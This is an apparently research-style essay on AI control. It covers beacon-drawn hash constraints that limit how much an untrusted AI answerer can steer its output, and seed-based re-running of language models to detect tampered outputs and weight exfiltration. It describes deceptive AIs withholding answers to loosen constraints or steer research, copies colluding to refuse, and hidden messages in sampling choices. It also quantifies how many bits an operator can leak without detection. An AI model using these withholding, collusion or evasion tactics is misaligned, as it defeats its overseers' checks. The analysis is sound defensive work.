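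With sixteen seeds instead of one, the chance that a harmful answer can pass rises from 0.05% to 0.8%. If the checker likes one valid answer in ten, the chance of getting an answer the checker likes rises from 3.9% to 47%. Karamuk and colleagues exclude RANDAO from their protocol for this reason.

A verifiable delay function makes the result too slow to compute in time. Mondal and colleagues list three properties: the function takes a set number of sequential steps, it has a unique output, and anyone can verify that output quickly. The usual construction repeatedly squares a number modulo a large number. For example, repeatedly squaring 2 modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, then 4 again. More processors do not speed this up, because each squaring needs the previous result.

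Someone who knows the factors of N can take a shortcut. Since 77 = 7 × 11, exponents can be reduced modulo 6 × 10 = 60, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. The thousandth squaring therefore gives 2¹⁶, which is 9 modulo 77 and takes only four squarings to compute. The delay holds only if nobody knows the factors, so a new method of factoring would break it.

In the Unicorn protocol, participants publish their numbers openly within a fixed period, and a delay function is applied to the combined numbers to produce the output. If the delay is long enough, the last participant cannot find out how a contribution would affect the output before the period ends. However, somebody has to compute the whole delay in every round. In the Bicorn protocols, the participants can skip the delay and compute the result at once if they all cooperate. If one participant withholds its number,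 the others recover the result by computing the delay function. The participant who withheld can learn the result before the others but cannot change it. Learning it early does no harm if the question was frozen before the participants made their commitments.

The delay needed depends on the attacker's hardware and on how much early knowledge is worth. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, give an example in which an attacker rents machines three times faster than everyone else's for 5 cents a second. Beating a five-second delay then costs about 8 cents. If early knowledge is worth $10, the delay has to be 10 minutes to make the attack unprofitable, and at $100 it has to be 100 minutes.

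In their formula the break-even delay grows in proportion to the prize. If steering an answer were worth a million dollars, the delay would have to be almost two years, so cost alone can't protect an important question. Timing can protect it, because a participant has to finish the computation before the period for contributions closes. With a one-minute period and hardware ten times faster, the top of the range Shang and Chen cite, any delay longer than ten minutes is enough.

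Another approach randomises the order of the reveals. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) has each participant hash its secret twice and publish the result. All participants then reveal their single hashes, which together determine the order in which they must reveal the secrets. An attacker with one of ten secrets reveals last only a tenth of the time, but can still withhold its secret when that happens. It might also refuse to reveal its single hash if it sees that the order will be unfavourable. Participants pay a deposit to discourage this. Lee and Gee leave formal security proofs to future work, and withholding achieves nothing in quicknet, so a checker has little reason to prefer this method to quicknet.

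| Beacon | New value | Who could know it early | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Every minute | An insider or intruder at NIST | An insider or intruder at NIST |
| quicknet | Every 3 seconds | Enough colluding members, or someone who breaks its elliptic curve | Nobody, though enough members could delay it |
| CURBy | Every few minutes, about 17 hours a day | NIST's experimenters, if they could also predict drand | The same people, or operators who falsely declare a run failed |
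| RANDAO | Every 6.4 minutes | The last proposers of an epoch | The last proposers, by withholding blocks |
| Unicorn | After each delay | A participant with fast enough hardware | The same participant, by choosing its contribution late |

### Freeze, register and wait

With a beacon, the checker no longer has to produce any randomness:

1. The asker and the checker freeze the six items listed earlier, which include the question, the specification and k. They also name the beacon and the exact round. Let H be the SHA-512 hash of all this.
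2. They register H in public, somewhere that records the time reliably.
3. They wait for the named round. Let R be its value.
4. Anyone can now compute the seed, Z = SHA-512(H ‖ R), where ‖ means that one string follows the other.
5. The checker derives the hash function h from Z and gives it to the answerer, which looks for a survivor.

NIST's draft recommends the same sequence for choosing which polling places to audit after an election. It also describes how to stretch a seed to as many bits as needed, by computing V = SHA-512(0 ‖ Z) and then SHA-512(1 ‖ V ‖ i) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 and 1 written as single bytes. A and b need 21,021 bits, which takes 42 of these outputs.

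Because the seed is a hash that includes H, questions that wait for the same round get unrelated constraints. But an asker can also get another draw in the same round by changing a comma and registering the question again, so someone has to limit how often an asker can register. If the seed were R alone, both registrations would share a constraint.

The asker can keep the question private until the draw by publishing only H. Someone might guess a short question from its hash, so in that case the frozen material should include a nonce, as a commitment does.

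The wait has to be long enough for people to see H before R appears. In its draft, NIST suggests publishing the hash at least a day ahead, which is 28,800 rounds on quicknet. If users cannot publish in advance, NIST tells them to take the pulse at noon, preferably on the first of the month. An odd time such as 17:35 would raise suspicion that they had tried many pulses and kept the best.

A checker who doubts quicknet's elliptic curve can also hash in a NIST pulse, as long as the pulse comes before the quicknet round. Suppose the question names the NIST pulse at 12:00 and the quicknet round at 12:05. A corrupt NIST insider would have to choose the pulse without knowing the quicknet value. Someone who could predict quicknet would still not know the NIST pulse until noon, when the question is already frozen. In the reverse order, the insider could see the quicknet value and then pick a pulse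 to suit it. Quicknet can safely go last because nobody can choose its values. CURBy uses the same order, with the photon data first and drand afterwards.

The frozen rules also have to cover missing values. The Algorand Foundation's *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident* describes a beacon that was down for about 23 minutes after a configuration change and then caught up. If quicknet stops, the checker should wait for the named round, because that round's value is already determined and the servers can produce it late. But if NIST skips a pulse, that pulse will never exist. A rule that substitutes the next pulse would let an insider reject an unfavorable one by staging an outage, so it is safer to let the question lapse and record the attempt.

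### Why the value can be public

NIST warns users never to use beacon values as secret keys, because everyone can see them, but a constraint's seed does not need to be secret. The answerer has to know the seed to find an answer that survives, and because the seed is drawn after the freeze, the answerer cannot use it to change which answers survive.

It also doesn't matter if the answerer sees R a second before the checker. The answerer could gain by predicting R before the freeze, altering the frozen material afterwards, or taking over enough of the beacon's servers. Publishing R doesn't help it do any of these, and lets outsiders recompute the seed without asking the checker for anything.

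### NoCherry

The weak step in this procedure is registration. If a friendly server operator falsely confirms that H arrived before R, the asker can write the question to fit the seed. Karamuk and colleagues designed the NoCherry protocol for this problem in a different setting, where the maintainers of a private AI benchmark want to show that its questions are good without publishing them all. If they reveal a sample, outsiders cannot tell whether it was drawn at random or picked from the best items.

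NoCherry works as follows:

1. The data holder hashes each item with a random string of its own. It signs the list of hashes together with the sampling rate, a name for the audit and the number of the current quicknet round, which is called the anchor.
2. It sends the signed list to several servers with independent operators. Each server notes the time and accepts the list only if the anchor round has begun and the round two after it is still more than a second away, with a second's allowance for clocks that disagree. A server that gets the list too late must reject it and may not use a later round instead.
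3. The value of the second round after the anchor, hashed with the list, determines the sample. Each server signs a receipt that records this.
4. The data holder reveals the selected items. Anyone can check them against the receipts offline, and a selected item that the holder does not reveal counts as a failure.

Users decide beforehand which servers' receipts they require. The sample is unbiased if at least one of those servers is honest and the beacon's colluding members are too few to predict its output.

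Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor with three servers and the live beacon, delaying some submissions so that they reached the servers up to three seconds apart. When each server used the next round after a submission arrived, the servers used different rounds in 19 of 60 trials with a one-second spread and in all 60 with a three-second spread. In 208 of the 211 trials where the servers used different rounds, the two rounds also gave different samples. For a constrained question, this would let the asker choose between two seeds.

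With the anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and servers that accepted the same list always used the same round. Many submissions were rejected partly because 420 of the 630 trials deliberately waited one to six seconds before submitting. Among prompt submissions, 70% succeeded when the sender took the anchor from a public relay, whose "latest" value was often out of date, and 97% succeeded when the sender also checked its own clock. All three servers ran on a local test system, so the experiment did not measure internet delays. Such delays matter little to an asker, who can name a round a day ahead instead of six seconds ahead.

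### Backdating

A dishonest server can wait until the beacon value is public, register a list that suits it, and write an earlier time on the receipt. Nobody can detect this from the receipt. The anchor does not help, because it fixes which round applies but does not prove when the list arrived.

An asker that can backdate a question knows R while writing it. The asker can test drafts, as it could if the seed were a hash of the question, and register the one it likes with the previous day's date.

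If several servers are required, cheating works only if all of them lie, so they should belong to organisations that are unlikely to conspire, such as a university, a rival company and a foreign institute. Karamuk and colleagues also suggest an external timestamping service but have not yet built it in. This is easy to add for a question, because the asker only has to timestamp one hash, H.

### Repeated registrations and abandoned draws

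Even with honest servers, a data holder can register the same data many times, with the items in a different order each time, and show only the best sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and each sample contains 100 items. One sample misses all the bad items with probability 0.35. If one sample catches a bad item with probability P, at least one of g samples misses them all with probability 1 − Pᵍ. Five attempts therefore raise the probability from 0.35 to 1 − 0.65⁵, or 0.88. With 50 bad items, five attempts raise it only from 0.0045 to 0.022.

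Registering a constrained question five times would do much less damage, because each draw is so unlikely to admit a harmful answer. The chance that one can pass rises from 0.05% to about 0.24%. A biased asker who likes one valid answer in ten gains more, as its chance of getting an answer it likes rises from 3.9% to 18%. With a hundred registrations, it would almost certainly get one.

As a defence, NoCherry has each server accept only one list per name. A name consists of the holder's public key, a series and a number, where the series and number might identify the third audit of a certain benchmark. Users agree on the name beforehand and demand receipts for the same list from every required server. One honest server is then enough to prevent a second list from passing under that name.

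The holder can still abandon a draw. It sees the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, before anyone else has seen a receipt. If the sample looks bad, the holder can keep quiet about it, claim that a server failed to respond, and ask for a new name. Such failures do happen. Even with the better choice of anchor, 14 of 140 prompt trials did not reach all three servers.

Users therefore check the holder's account by asking every required server, after the draw, what it has registered under the name. If any server has a list signed by the holder, that list counts, and the audit fails unless the holder completes it. Users allow a new name only if every server answers and none has a record of the old one. The drawback is that a real technical failure at one server also fails the audit.

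An asker can abandon draws in the same way by registering many questions. It could register a hundred versions of a question as separate projects, look at the hundred seeds, and continue only with the version whose survivor it likes. The published question would still have a valid registration and a properly drawn seed. To prevent this, each registered question needs a number in a public series and must end with a published result, even if the result is that no answer survived or the asker gave up. An outsider who finds one version can then see what happened to the other 99.

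Asking a hundred different questions is legitimate, and the bound for each is still 1/2,048. The series only has to show all hundred questions, so that nobody thinks the one favourable result came from a single draw.

None of this works if the asker can register under other identities, and anyone can easily create more signing keys. NoCherry leaves it to the people who run the audit to prevent this. In the first planned use, a video benchmark, each institution is invited and has one identity. An AI company could likewise register all its questions under one company key, but the servers cannot detect whether a contractor has registered the same question on its behalf.

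## When the answerer returns nothing and the seed is drawn again

Even when nobody could foresee or choose the seed, an honest answerer usually has nothing to return. In the running example, with k = 21, 61% of draws have no survivor. A dishonest answerer that finds a survivor it dislikes can also return nothing, and the checker cannot tell the difference. Fischer made this point about proofs in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*. If no proof arrives, the statement may be false, or the AI may have failed to find a proof or refused to give one.

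Drawing another seed whenever the answerer returns nothing lets the answerer grind by rejecting one fair draw after another until it gets a result it likes.

### How redraws add up

Suppose the checker allows up to R draws and accepts the first answer it receives. An answerer trying to get a harmful answer accepted returns nothing until one survives a draw. Its chance is at most 1/2,048 on each draw, so at most R/2,048 over all R draws. The answerer can also choose which draw to answer, or answer none. If no draw has more than one survivor, it has at most R + 1 options, so its choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

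| Draws allowed (R) | Chance that an honest answerer never has a survivor | Chance of a harmful answer (at most) | Choice of draw (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.05% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 22% | 0.15% | 2 bits |
| 5 | 8% | 0.24% | 2.6 bits |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.49% | 3.5 bits |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.98% | 4.4 bits |
| 100 | practically 0 | 4.9% | 6.7 bits |

Without a cap on the number of draws, an honest answerer needs about two and a half on average. Draws beyond the tenth hardly help an honest answerer but keep helping a dishonest one.

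Restarting the model between draws so that it can't remember earlier ones doesn't lower the figures in the harmful column. Every copy can follow the same policy of answering only with a harmful survivor, without knowing which draw it is facing.

About 9% of draws have more than one survivor, and a series of ten has a 61% chance of including at least one such draw. The answerer's choice then depends on the total number of survivors, M, and is log₂(M + 1) bits, counting silence as an option. Ten draws at k = 21 have five survivors on average, and five survivors give 2.6 bits. This is less than the 3.5 bits in the table because the answerer has no choice in an empty draw. At k = 18, ten draws have about 40 survivors, which give 5.4 bits, and the bound on a harmful answer rises to 3.9%.

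If the answerer is willing to wait, redrawing the seed has much the same effect as lowering k. Eight draws at k = 21 together leave four survivors on average, leave none 2% of the time, and admit a harmful answer with probability at most 1/256. A single draw at k = 18 has the same figures. The advantage of separate draws is that the checker sees how often the answerer returned nothing.

Ten silent draws in a row are hard to interpret. If there really are 2²⁰ valid answers, an honest answerer would be silent that many times only 0.7% of the time. If the checker has overestimated and there are only 2¹⁷, this would happen 54% of the time. The checker should lower k if it has overestimated, but if the answerer is holding out for a looser constraint, lowering k gives it one.

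### Searching for the right number of constraints

Christiano's scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* doesn't require the owner to estimate how many valid answers there are, because the owner finds the right k by asking a series of genies. The owner frees a genie if the filter reports a "yes" and destroys it otherwise.

The 80 or so questions come from two binary searches. The first finds the shortest proof length at which a genie succeeds. If the proof may be up to a trillion symbols long, this takes about 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The owner then fixes that length and searches for the largest number of random constraints that a proof can still satisfy. That number is also at most about a trillion, so this search takes another 40 questions. One last genie then sends the proof.

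A "yes" reliably shows that at least one survivor exists at that value of k, because the filter has checked a proof. A "no" can mean that there is no survivor, that the genie could not find one, or that it withheld one. Christiano pointed out in the comments that a genie that cannot find a proof has no influence, since nothing it sends will produce a "yes". A genie that has found a proof can only change the filter's report from "yes" to "no".

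The search works well if the genies are honest. Suppose the constraint for each k uses the first k bits of a single hash, so that every survivor at k + 1 is also a survivor at k. The search then ends at the largest k with any survivors. Under fully independent hashing, exactly one survivor remains at that k about 72% of the time, compared with at most 37% for a k fixed in advance.

But a few false answers ruin it. In the running example with 1,000-bit answers, suppose the owner searches for k between 0 and 1,023. The honest result is "no" for the first five questions, at k = 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32. At k = 16, about 16 answers survive, so the honest result is "yes". If the genie withholds its proof, the owner counts that as a "no" and tries k = 8, then 4, 2 and 1. If proofs are withheld at those values too, the search ends at k = 0, where the last genie may send any valid answer, including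 a harmful one.

### Loosening the constraint after a refusal

Fischer warned in *How to safely use an optimizer* that if an AI gives no answer, the checker will be tempted to try again with an easier constraint. A deceptive AI can therefore keep withholding answers until the constraint is loose enough for a dangerous answer to pass.

A commenter proposed starting with an extremely hard constraint and slowly relaxing it. The checker would get many failures and then a proof, and the AI would have had only a couple of bits of freedom in choosing that proof. Fischer replied that this is quite dangerous if the AI is withholding answers. The commenter responded that one should stop using such an AI, but the checker would first have to recognise that it was withholding answers.

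Suppose the checker starts at k = 40 and, each time the answerer returns nothing, lowers k by one and draws a new seed. With 2²⁰ valid answers, an honest answerer will have returned something by k = 19 in 98% of cases. A dishonest answerer that waits for a harmful survivor has at most a 1/256 chance of getting one by then. If the checker continues, that chance rises to about 6% by k = 15 and 98% by k = 9, so the dishonest answerer only has to keep returning nothing for ten steps longer than an honest one would.

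Each redraw at k = 21 adds 1/2,048 to the risk, while lowering k by one doubles the risk per draw. It can therefore be reasonable to lower k gradually if the checker sets a minimum before the first draw. Choosing that minimum again requires an estimate of the number of valid answers. Fischer suggests looking at similar but easier problems with known solutions, which at least doesn't depend on what the answerer chooses to reveal about the current question.

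### Why a better constraint cannot prevent silence

If a constraint always left exactly one answer, the checker would know that an answerer that returned nothing had either refused or failed to find it. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues show in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* why nobody should expect to find such a constraint.

One of their limits applies to any constraint chosen without looking at the question, such as a random hash. Suppose the valid answers are scattered at random among all strings, and their number is roughly known. If x valid answers satisfy the constraint on average, the chance that exactly one does is about x · e⁻ˣ, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = 1. The running example reaches this maximum at k = 20, so no other hash would do better. Pairwise independent hashing guarantees a chance of only 1/4 or more if the number of valid answers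 is a known power of two, and 1/8 or more if the number is known only to within a factor of two.

If the number of valid answers is unknown, the upper bound on the chance of leaving exactly one is far lower. Dell and colleagues let the expected number of valid answers be any power of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹, all equally likely. Any one constraint works well for only a few of these n sizes, so the average chance of leaving exactly one answer is at most a constant divided by n. For 1,000-bit answers, the bound is about 0.14%.

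These two limits need no unproved assumptions, but they don't cover constraints that depend on the question. For those, Dell and colleagues prove that if an efficient procedure left exactly one answer noticeably more than two-thirds of the time, every problem with quickly checkable solutions would have a small circuit that solves it. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, which they consider unlikely.

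The proof combines two questions, A and B, each with at most one answer, into a single question that an answer to either one solves. If B has no answer, A's answer is the only one and must survive more than two-thirds of the time. So if it survives less often, B must have an answer. If A and B have different answers, these cannot both survive more than two-thirds of the time, because they would then survive together in more than a third of the runs, leaving too few runs with exactly one survivor. So for any two solvable questions, the answer to one of them can be used to show that the other is solvable. A short table of solved questions, about as many as a question has bits, is then enough to recognise every solvable question of that length.

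Dell and colleagues derive the same consequence from a procedure that always leaves at least one survivor when a question is solvable, even if it isolates a single answer only occasionally. A checker therefore has to accept either some empty draws or enough survivors to make empty draws rare. Christiano's search avoids these limits only because the genies' replies reveal how many valid answers there are, and those replies can be false.

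### How much a refusal can achieve

A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* said an AI could send one bit per query by choosing whether to refuse, and wondered whether it could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". A kilobyte would take about 8,000 queries. Fischer shared the concern and thought the total could be well over a kilobyte if people let the AI trick them into asking many questions, changing their questions or loosening the constraint.

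Gwern's example of a single dangerous bit was the choice between PostgreSQL and MongoDB, with its insecure default passwords. The reply was that chance decides how two surviving answers differ.

That reply is right about a single draw, and it is strongest for rare properties, because two random survivors almost never differ in a property that one answer in a thousand has. But if half of all valid plans use MongoDB, two survivors differ in whether they use it half the time. An AI that can pick between them gets MongoDB 75% of the time instead of 50%.

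Redraws weaken the reply much further. Gwern also imagined that the AI would eliminate candidate plans containing PostgreSQL, and an answerer can do this by returning nothing whenever no surviving plan uses MongoDB. The table shows how often an answerer can get a property it wants at k = 21, under fully independent hashing.

| Share of valid answers with the property | Honest answerer, when it answers | Selective answerer, up to 10 draws | Selective answerer, up to 100 draws |
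|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 92% | practically 100% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1/1,024 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

A cap of ten draws still protects well against rare answers that an AI would have to search for. It does little to stop an AI from steering by a property that many answers share, which is the kind of danger Gwern had in mind. If the asker knows that a choice matters, such as which database to use, they should fix it in the specification before the freeze.

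An AI could also use refusals to influence which questions people ask, withholding some answers and giving others so that its questioners gradually move towards a plan that suits it. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, Fischer called this "strategic non-cooperation" and considered it a potentially fatal obstacle. The strategy could work even if every answer were harmless, and hash constraints on individual answers would not prevent it.

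### Copies that cooperate

Christiano tried to give each genie a reason not to refuse. Each genie wants its own release more than anything else, and it gets released only if it provides a proof when it can. A genie that falsely answered "no" would be giving up its own release to benefit later genies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that genies in similar situations could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate without communicating. Jacob Steinhardt suggested, as an example, that they might all settle on the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message and answer "no" to any question that would rule it out.

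The defenders answered that this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate. Here a genie that lies gets the worst outcome it can imagine, and later genies can offer nothing that would make up for it. Christiano added that the genies could talk freely, since the scheme relied on their preferences and not on keeping them apart. Those preferences could be as simple as caring only about whether someone presses the AI's reward button before its punishment button.

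This defence works if the preferences are exactly as described. One of the defenders, jimrandomh, conceded that they probably would not be, because a genie might expect that whoever took over the universe could undo its punishment. Christiano later added that nobody knew how to prove that even the button-pressing AI would cooperate. It might suspect that it was in a simulation, and that someone would press the real button only if the simulated AI held back.

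In 2012 Wei Dai raised a further difficulty, with a link to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that puzzle, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and a digit of π decides which of them controls the universe. The AI in control can make 10¹⁰ of the object it wants, or hand over control so that the other can make 10²⁰ of the object it wants. Before they know the digit, both would gain by agreeing that the winner will hand over control. It is unclear whether the winner should still honour the deal once it knows the digit. If it should, a genie might likewise commit to cooperating before it looks for a proof, while it doesn't yet know whether it will lose by the deal.

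Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme did not work. The post now includes a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* makes the same objection to limiting AIs to short answers, because many such AIs could cooperate to bring about a less restricted AI that rewards them all.

Copies of a language model can cooperate without a theory of bargaining because they have the same weights. If one copy tends to withhold a certain kind of answer, the others probably do too. A checker should therefore treat all copies as one answerer and count every draw that any of them sees. The bound of R/2,048 then holds regardless of the copies' goals or how well they coordinate, because it depends only on the number of harmful answers and the number of seeds the checker draws. Christiano's search has no such bound,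 because it lowers k whenever a genie says "no".

### Rules for redraws, and what they cost

At the freeze, the checker should set the maximum number of draws and the source of every seed, so that nobody can argue for an extra draw after seeing how the earlier ones went. For the running example, ten named quicknet rounds an hour apart would do. Five draws would halve the risk of a harmful answer, but 8% of honest attempts would fail.

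With hourly rounds, a question can take ten hours. Deriving all ten seeds from one beacon value would be quicker, but the answerer would then see every survivor before choosing. With five survivors, the best one ranks on average at the 83rd percentile of the answerer's preferences. An answerer that has to accept or refuse each survivor before seeing the next can reach about the 78th. The difference is small, so a checker that needs an answer quickly might reasonably use a single beacon value.

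Every attempt should also take the same time. Christiano's filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports at exactly the ten-minute mark. If an answerer could choose the minute of its reply within a day, it would have 1,440 options, or 10.5 bits, far more than it gets from ten draws. Fischer would treat a late answer as a refusal. The checker then loses any honest answer that takes more than ten minutes, and a longer limit slows down every attempt, including those that finish early.

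The public record has to include attempts where the answerer returns nothing, for the same reason that it has to include draws an asker abandons. But the answerer can control the pattern of these silences, so recording them gives it a way to signal to anyone who can read the record.

After a silent draw, the checker can put the same question to a different model under the same seed. If both models would favour the same 1,024 harmful answers, this adds no risk, because the same answers survive. If each has its own set of 1,024, the bound doubles to 1/1,024, as it would with a redraw. If the second model finds a survivor, the first one missed or withheld it. If the two models return different survivors, the checker gets to choose between them unless a rule fixed at the freeze decides.

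This takes a second model capable enough to find valid answers, and such models may behave alike. Fischer noted in *How to safely use an optimizer* that all AIs above a certain level of ability might independently withhold answers to the same kinds of question. He thought this would be hard without getting caught, because each AI would have to predict which answers people could obtain another way. That is some reassurance if the models come from different developers, but very little if they are copies or closely related.

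A cruder remedy is to scrap or retrain a model whenever it returns nothing, but in the running example this would penalise an honest model in 61% of draws. A more sensible rule is to do so only when another model has found a survivor under the same seed, though even then the first model may just have been less capable.

When the draws run out, the question has to stay unanswered. Unless the checker counts the old draws too, slightly rewording a question can turn a limit of ten draws into twenty. To keep refusals from steering the research, Fischer suggested deciding in advance which question to ask after each possible result. He admitted that this could be a severe handicap, because people would need to know most of the steps to their goal before they started. Questions with fewer valid answers than the checker expected will go unanswered more often, even if the answerer is honest.

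## Recorded seeds in language models: what re-running can confirm

The closest experiments with real AI systems concern a different seed, the one a language model uses to choose its words. Anyone who has a copy of the model and the recorded seed can run the model again and compare the texts. This check limits what the operator, meaning the people and software that run the model, can do to an answer before sending it, but not which answers the model can give.

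### How a seed determines a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine probabilities. After "She opened the", these might be 60% for "door", 30% for "letter" and 10% for "box". The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 gives "door", one from 0.6 to 0.9 gives "letter", and a higher one gives "box". All the random numbers come from a generator that starts from the seed, so the same model, prompt, settings and seed should produce the same text.

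Many systems use an equivalent method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

In practice, repeated runs differ slightly because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the computer adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. These tiny differences matter when a random number falls close to the boundary between two words. If one machine computes 60.00% for "door" and another 60.01%, a draw of 0.60005 gives "letter" on the first and "door" on the second, and the two texts may have little in common from there.

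In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the responses as a tree, and about 95% of its points had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own server, the figure was 99.8%.

A checker feeds the finished text to a trusted copy of the model and computes, at each position, which token the seed would have picked given the preceding tokens in that text. One mismatch therefore doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. This is also several times faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all positions at once.

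### Detecting a changed model

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this comparison into a test. For each token the operator sent, they subtract its total from the highest total under the Gumbel-max trick. The gap is zero if the sent token has the highest total, close to zero if rounding swapped two nearly tied tokens, and usually larger if something else went wrong. They cap extreme gaps, average the gaps over many tokens, and compare the result with the average from honest runs.

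The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and responses of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used different GPUs and different ways of splitting the work between them. The other runs each had one setting deliberately changed. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is the chance that a batch from a changed system scores worse than an honest batch, so 50% is no better than guessing.

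| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Working memory stored in 8 bits | 83% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Temperature (degree of randomness) 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 53% | 56% | 62% | 77% |

The test could not reliably detect the temperature change when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it reliably.

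Over 98% of tokens typically matched exactly in honest runs, but 76% to 85% still matched when the operator used the wrong seed. This is because a model gives most tokens a probability close to 1, so almost any random number would select them. Only the less predictable tokens provide much evidence about the seed.

A checker without the seed can still test whether the text is about as probable as the model's texts usually are. Karvonen and colleagues got a degraded model past that test by adjusting its temperature until the average probability looked right. The same adjustment did not get it past the test that used the seed.

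They also checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off so that no seed was needed. Two services behaved roughly as advertised and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. Re-running can therefore show that an operator departed from the agreed set-up without showing why. The checker also needs the model's weights and the exact sampling procedure, so an outsider cannot test a closed model this way.

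### What the operator can still choose

Rinberg and colleagues studied a hostile operator, an intruder who controls a company's server and might smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. To test how much re-running would limit this, they generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts with four open models, two Llama and two Qwen.

The paper measures the operator's freedom much as residual influence is measured, but token by token, adding up the bits over the response. The seed left only about 2% of tokens undetermined. For Qwen3-30B, the checks cut the information an operator could send to less than 0.5% of what a free choice of tokens would allow. At that rate, an intruder who could otherwise steal a model in a day would need more than 200 days.

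That greatly improves protection against bulk theft, but it helps much less against someone who wants to steer one answer. Rinberg and colleagues put a free choice at about 16 bits per token, so 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits over 500 tokens. In the running example, the answerer needed only 20 bits to choose among all the valid answers. The 40 bits are an upper limit that a real operator would probably not reach, and most of the choices would be between near-synonyms. Even so, a small percentage of the free choice in a long text can be more than enough to choose between answers.

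A checker also has to decide how many mismatches justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that honest re-runs of four models disagreed on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and that 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised the alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous, they flagged at least 98% of honest series of 250 responses. Even if only one honest token in 10,000 set off the alarm, 250 responses of 500 tokens each would produce about a dozen false alarms.

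The alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises when mismatches with wide gaps are more frequent than in honest responses. On honest traffic the score does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%.

This method detected an operator who altered responses without knowing the seed in every simulated series, typically after 6 to 14 responses. An operator who knew the seed was harder to detect because it could make its changes where mismatches also occur with an honest operator. On Qwen3-30B, such an operator sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 responses without being detected. The total was about 2,000 bits, which is enough to leak a password but too little to steal a model.

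### Keeping the seed from the reader

How much an operator can send without being detected also depends on whether the intended reader knows the seed. Rinberg and colleagues prove a separate limit for each case.

If the reader knows the seed, the operator can send a message through its choice of response, using at most as many bits as it takes to number all the responses the check would accept. Rinberg and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to get close to this limit.

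For a reader without the seed, they use a simplified model in which each position independently has q acceptable tokens with probability p, and otherwise just one. The limit per token is then

(p + δ) · log₂ q,

where δ is a small safety margin. Their experiments suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, which gives roughly 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits over 500 tokens. The proof requires a seed with more bits than the response and random numbers that depend on the tokens already chosen. It also assumes that the operator has little time to search for favourable texts, which a checker could enforce by demanding a minimum speed. Rinberg and colleagues think this limit is loose, since it is unclear how a reader without the seed could make use of all the operator's choices. On the other hand, an attacker might find prompts with far more undetermined tokens than usual.

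Another published limit covers an operator that has to ask a trusted system for each random number. This limit is meant to be the strictest, but its formula gives 0.86 bits per token at the same values of p and q. The formula appears to treat tokens the operator can't choose as reliably wrong instead of random, so the figure of 0.02 is safer to rely on.

A sampling seed must stay secret, unlike the seed of a random constraint, which everyone may know once the question is frozen. Publishing a sampling seed later for auditors would also give it to any accomplice who had saved the text. An outside auditor would therefore need private access to the seeds.

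Whoever sets a sampling seed can use it to carry a hidden message, as Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steganography Without Modification*. Re-running the model would not expose the message, because the recorded seed does reproduce the text. The party under audit should therefore not choose the seed.

### What the checker has to trust

The limits that Rinberg and colleagues prove hold only under several assumptions:

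1. The server that re-runs the responses executes its code correctly, and intruders have not taken it over. It also sends out too little data to become a leak itself.
2. A tamper-evident log, to which people can add but from which they cannot delete, records every prompt, response and seed.
3. Nobody outside the checking process can predict or influence which responses it will re-run.
4. A trusted generator produces the random numbers. The operator can't choose them, bias them, or grind by restarting responses.
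5. The operator has no other way to send information, such as the timing of its replies.

The log matters most because the checker sees only what is in it. An intruder who can send one text and log another will pass every test. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each record in a Merkle tree, a structure with a single short hash that changes if any entry changes, and signing the hashes with a key that only the logging device holds.

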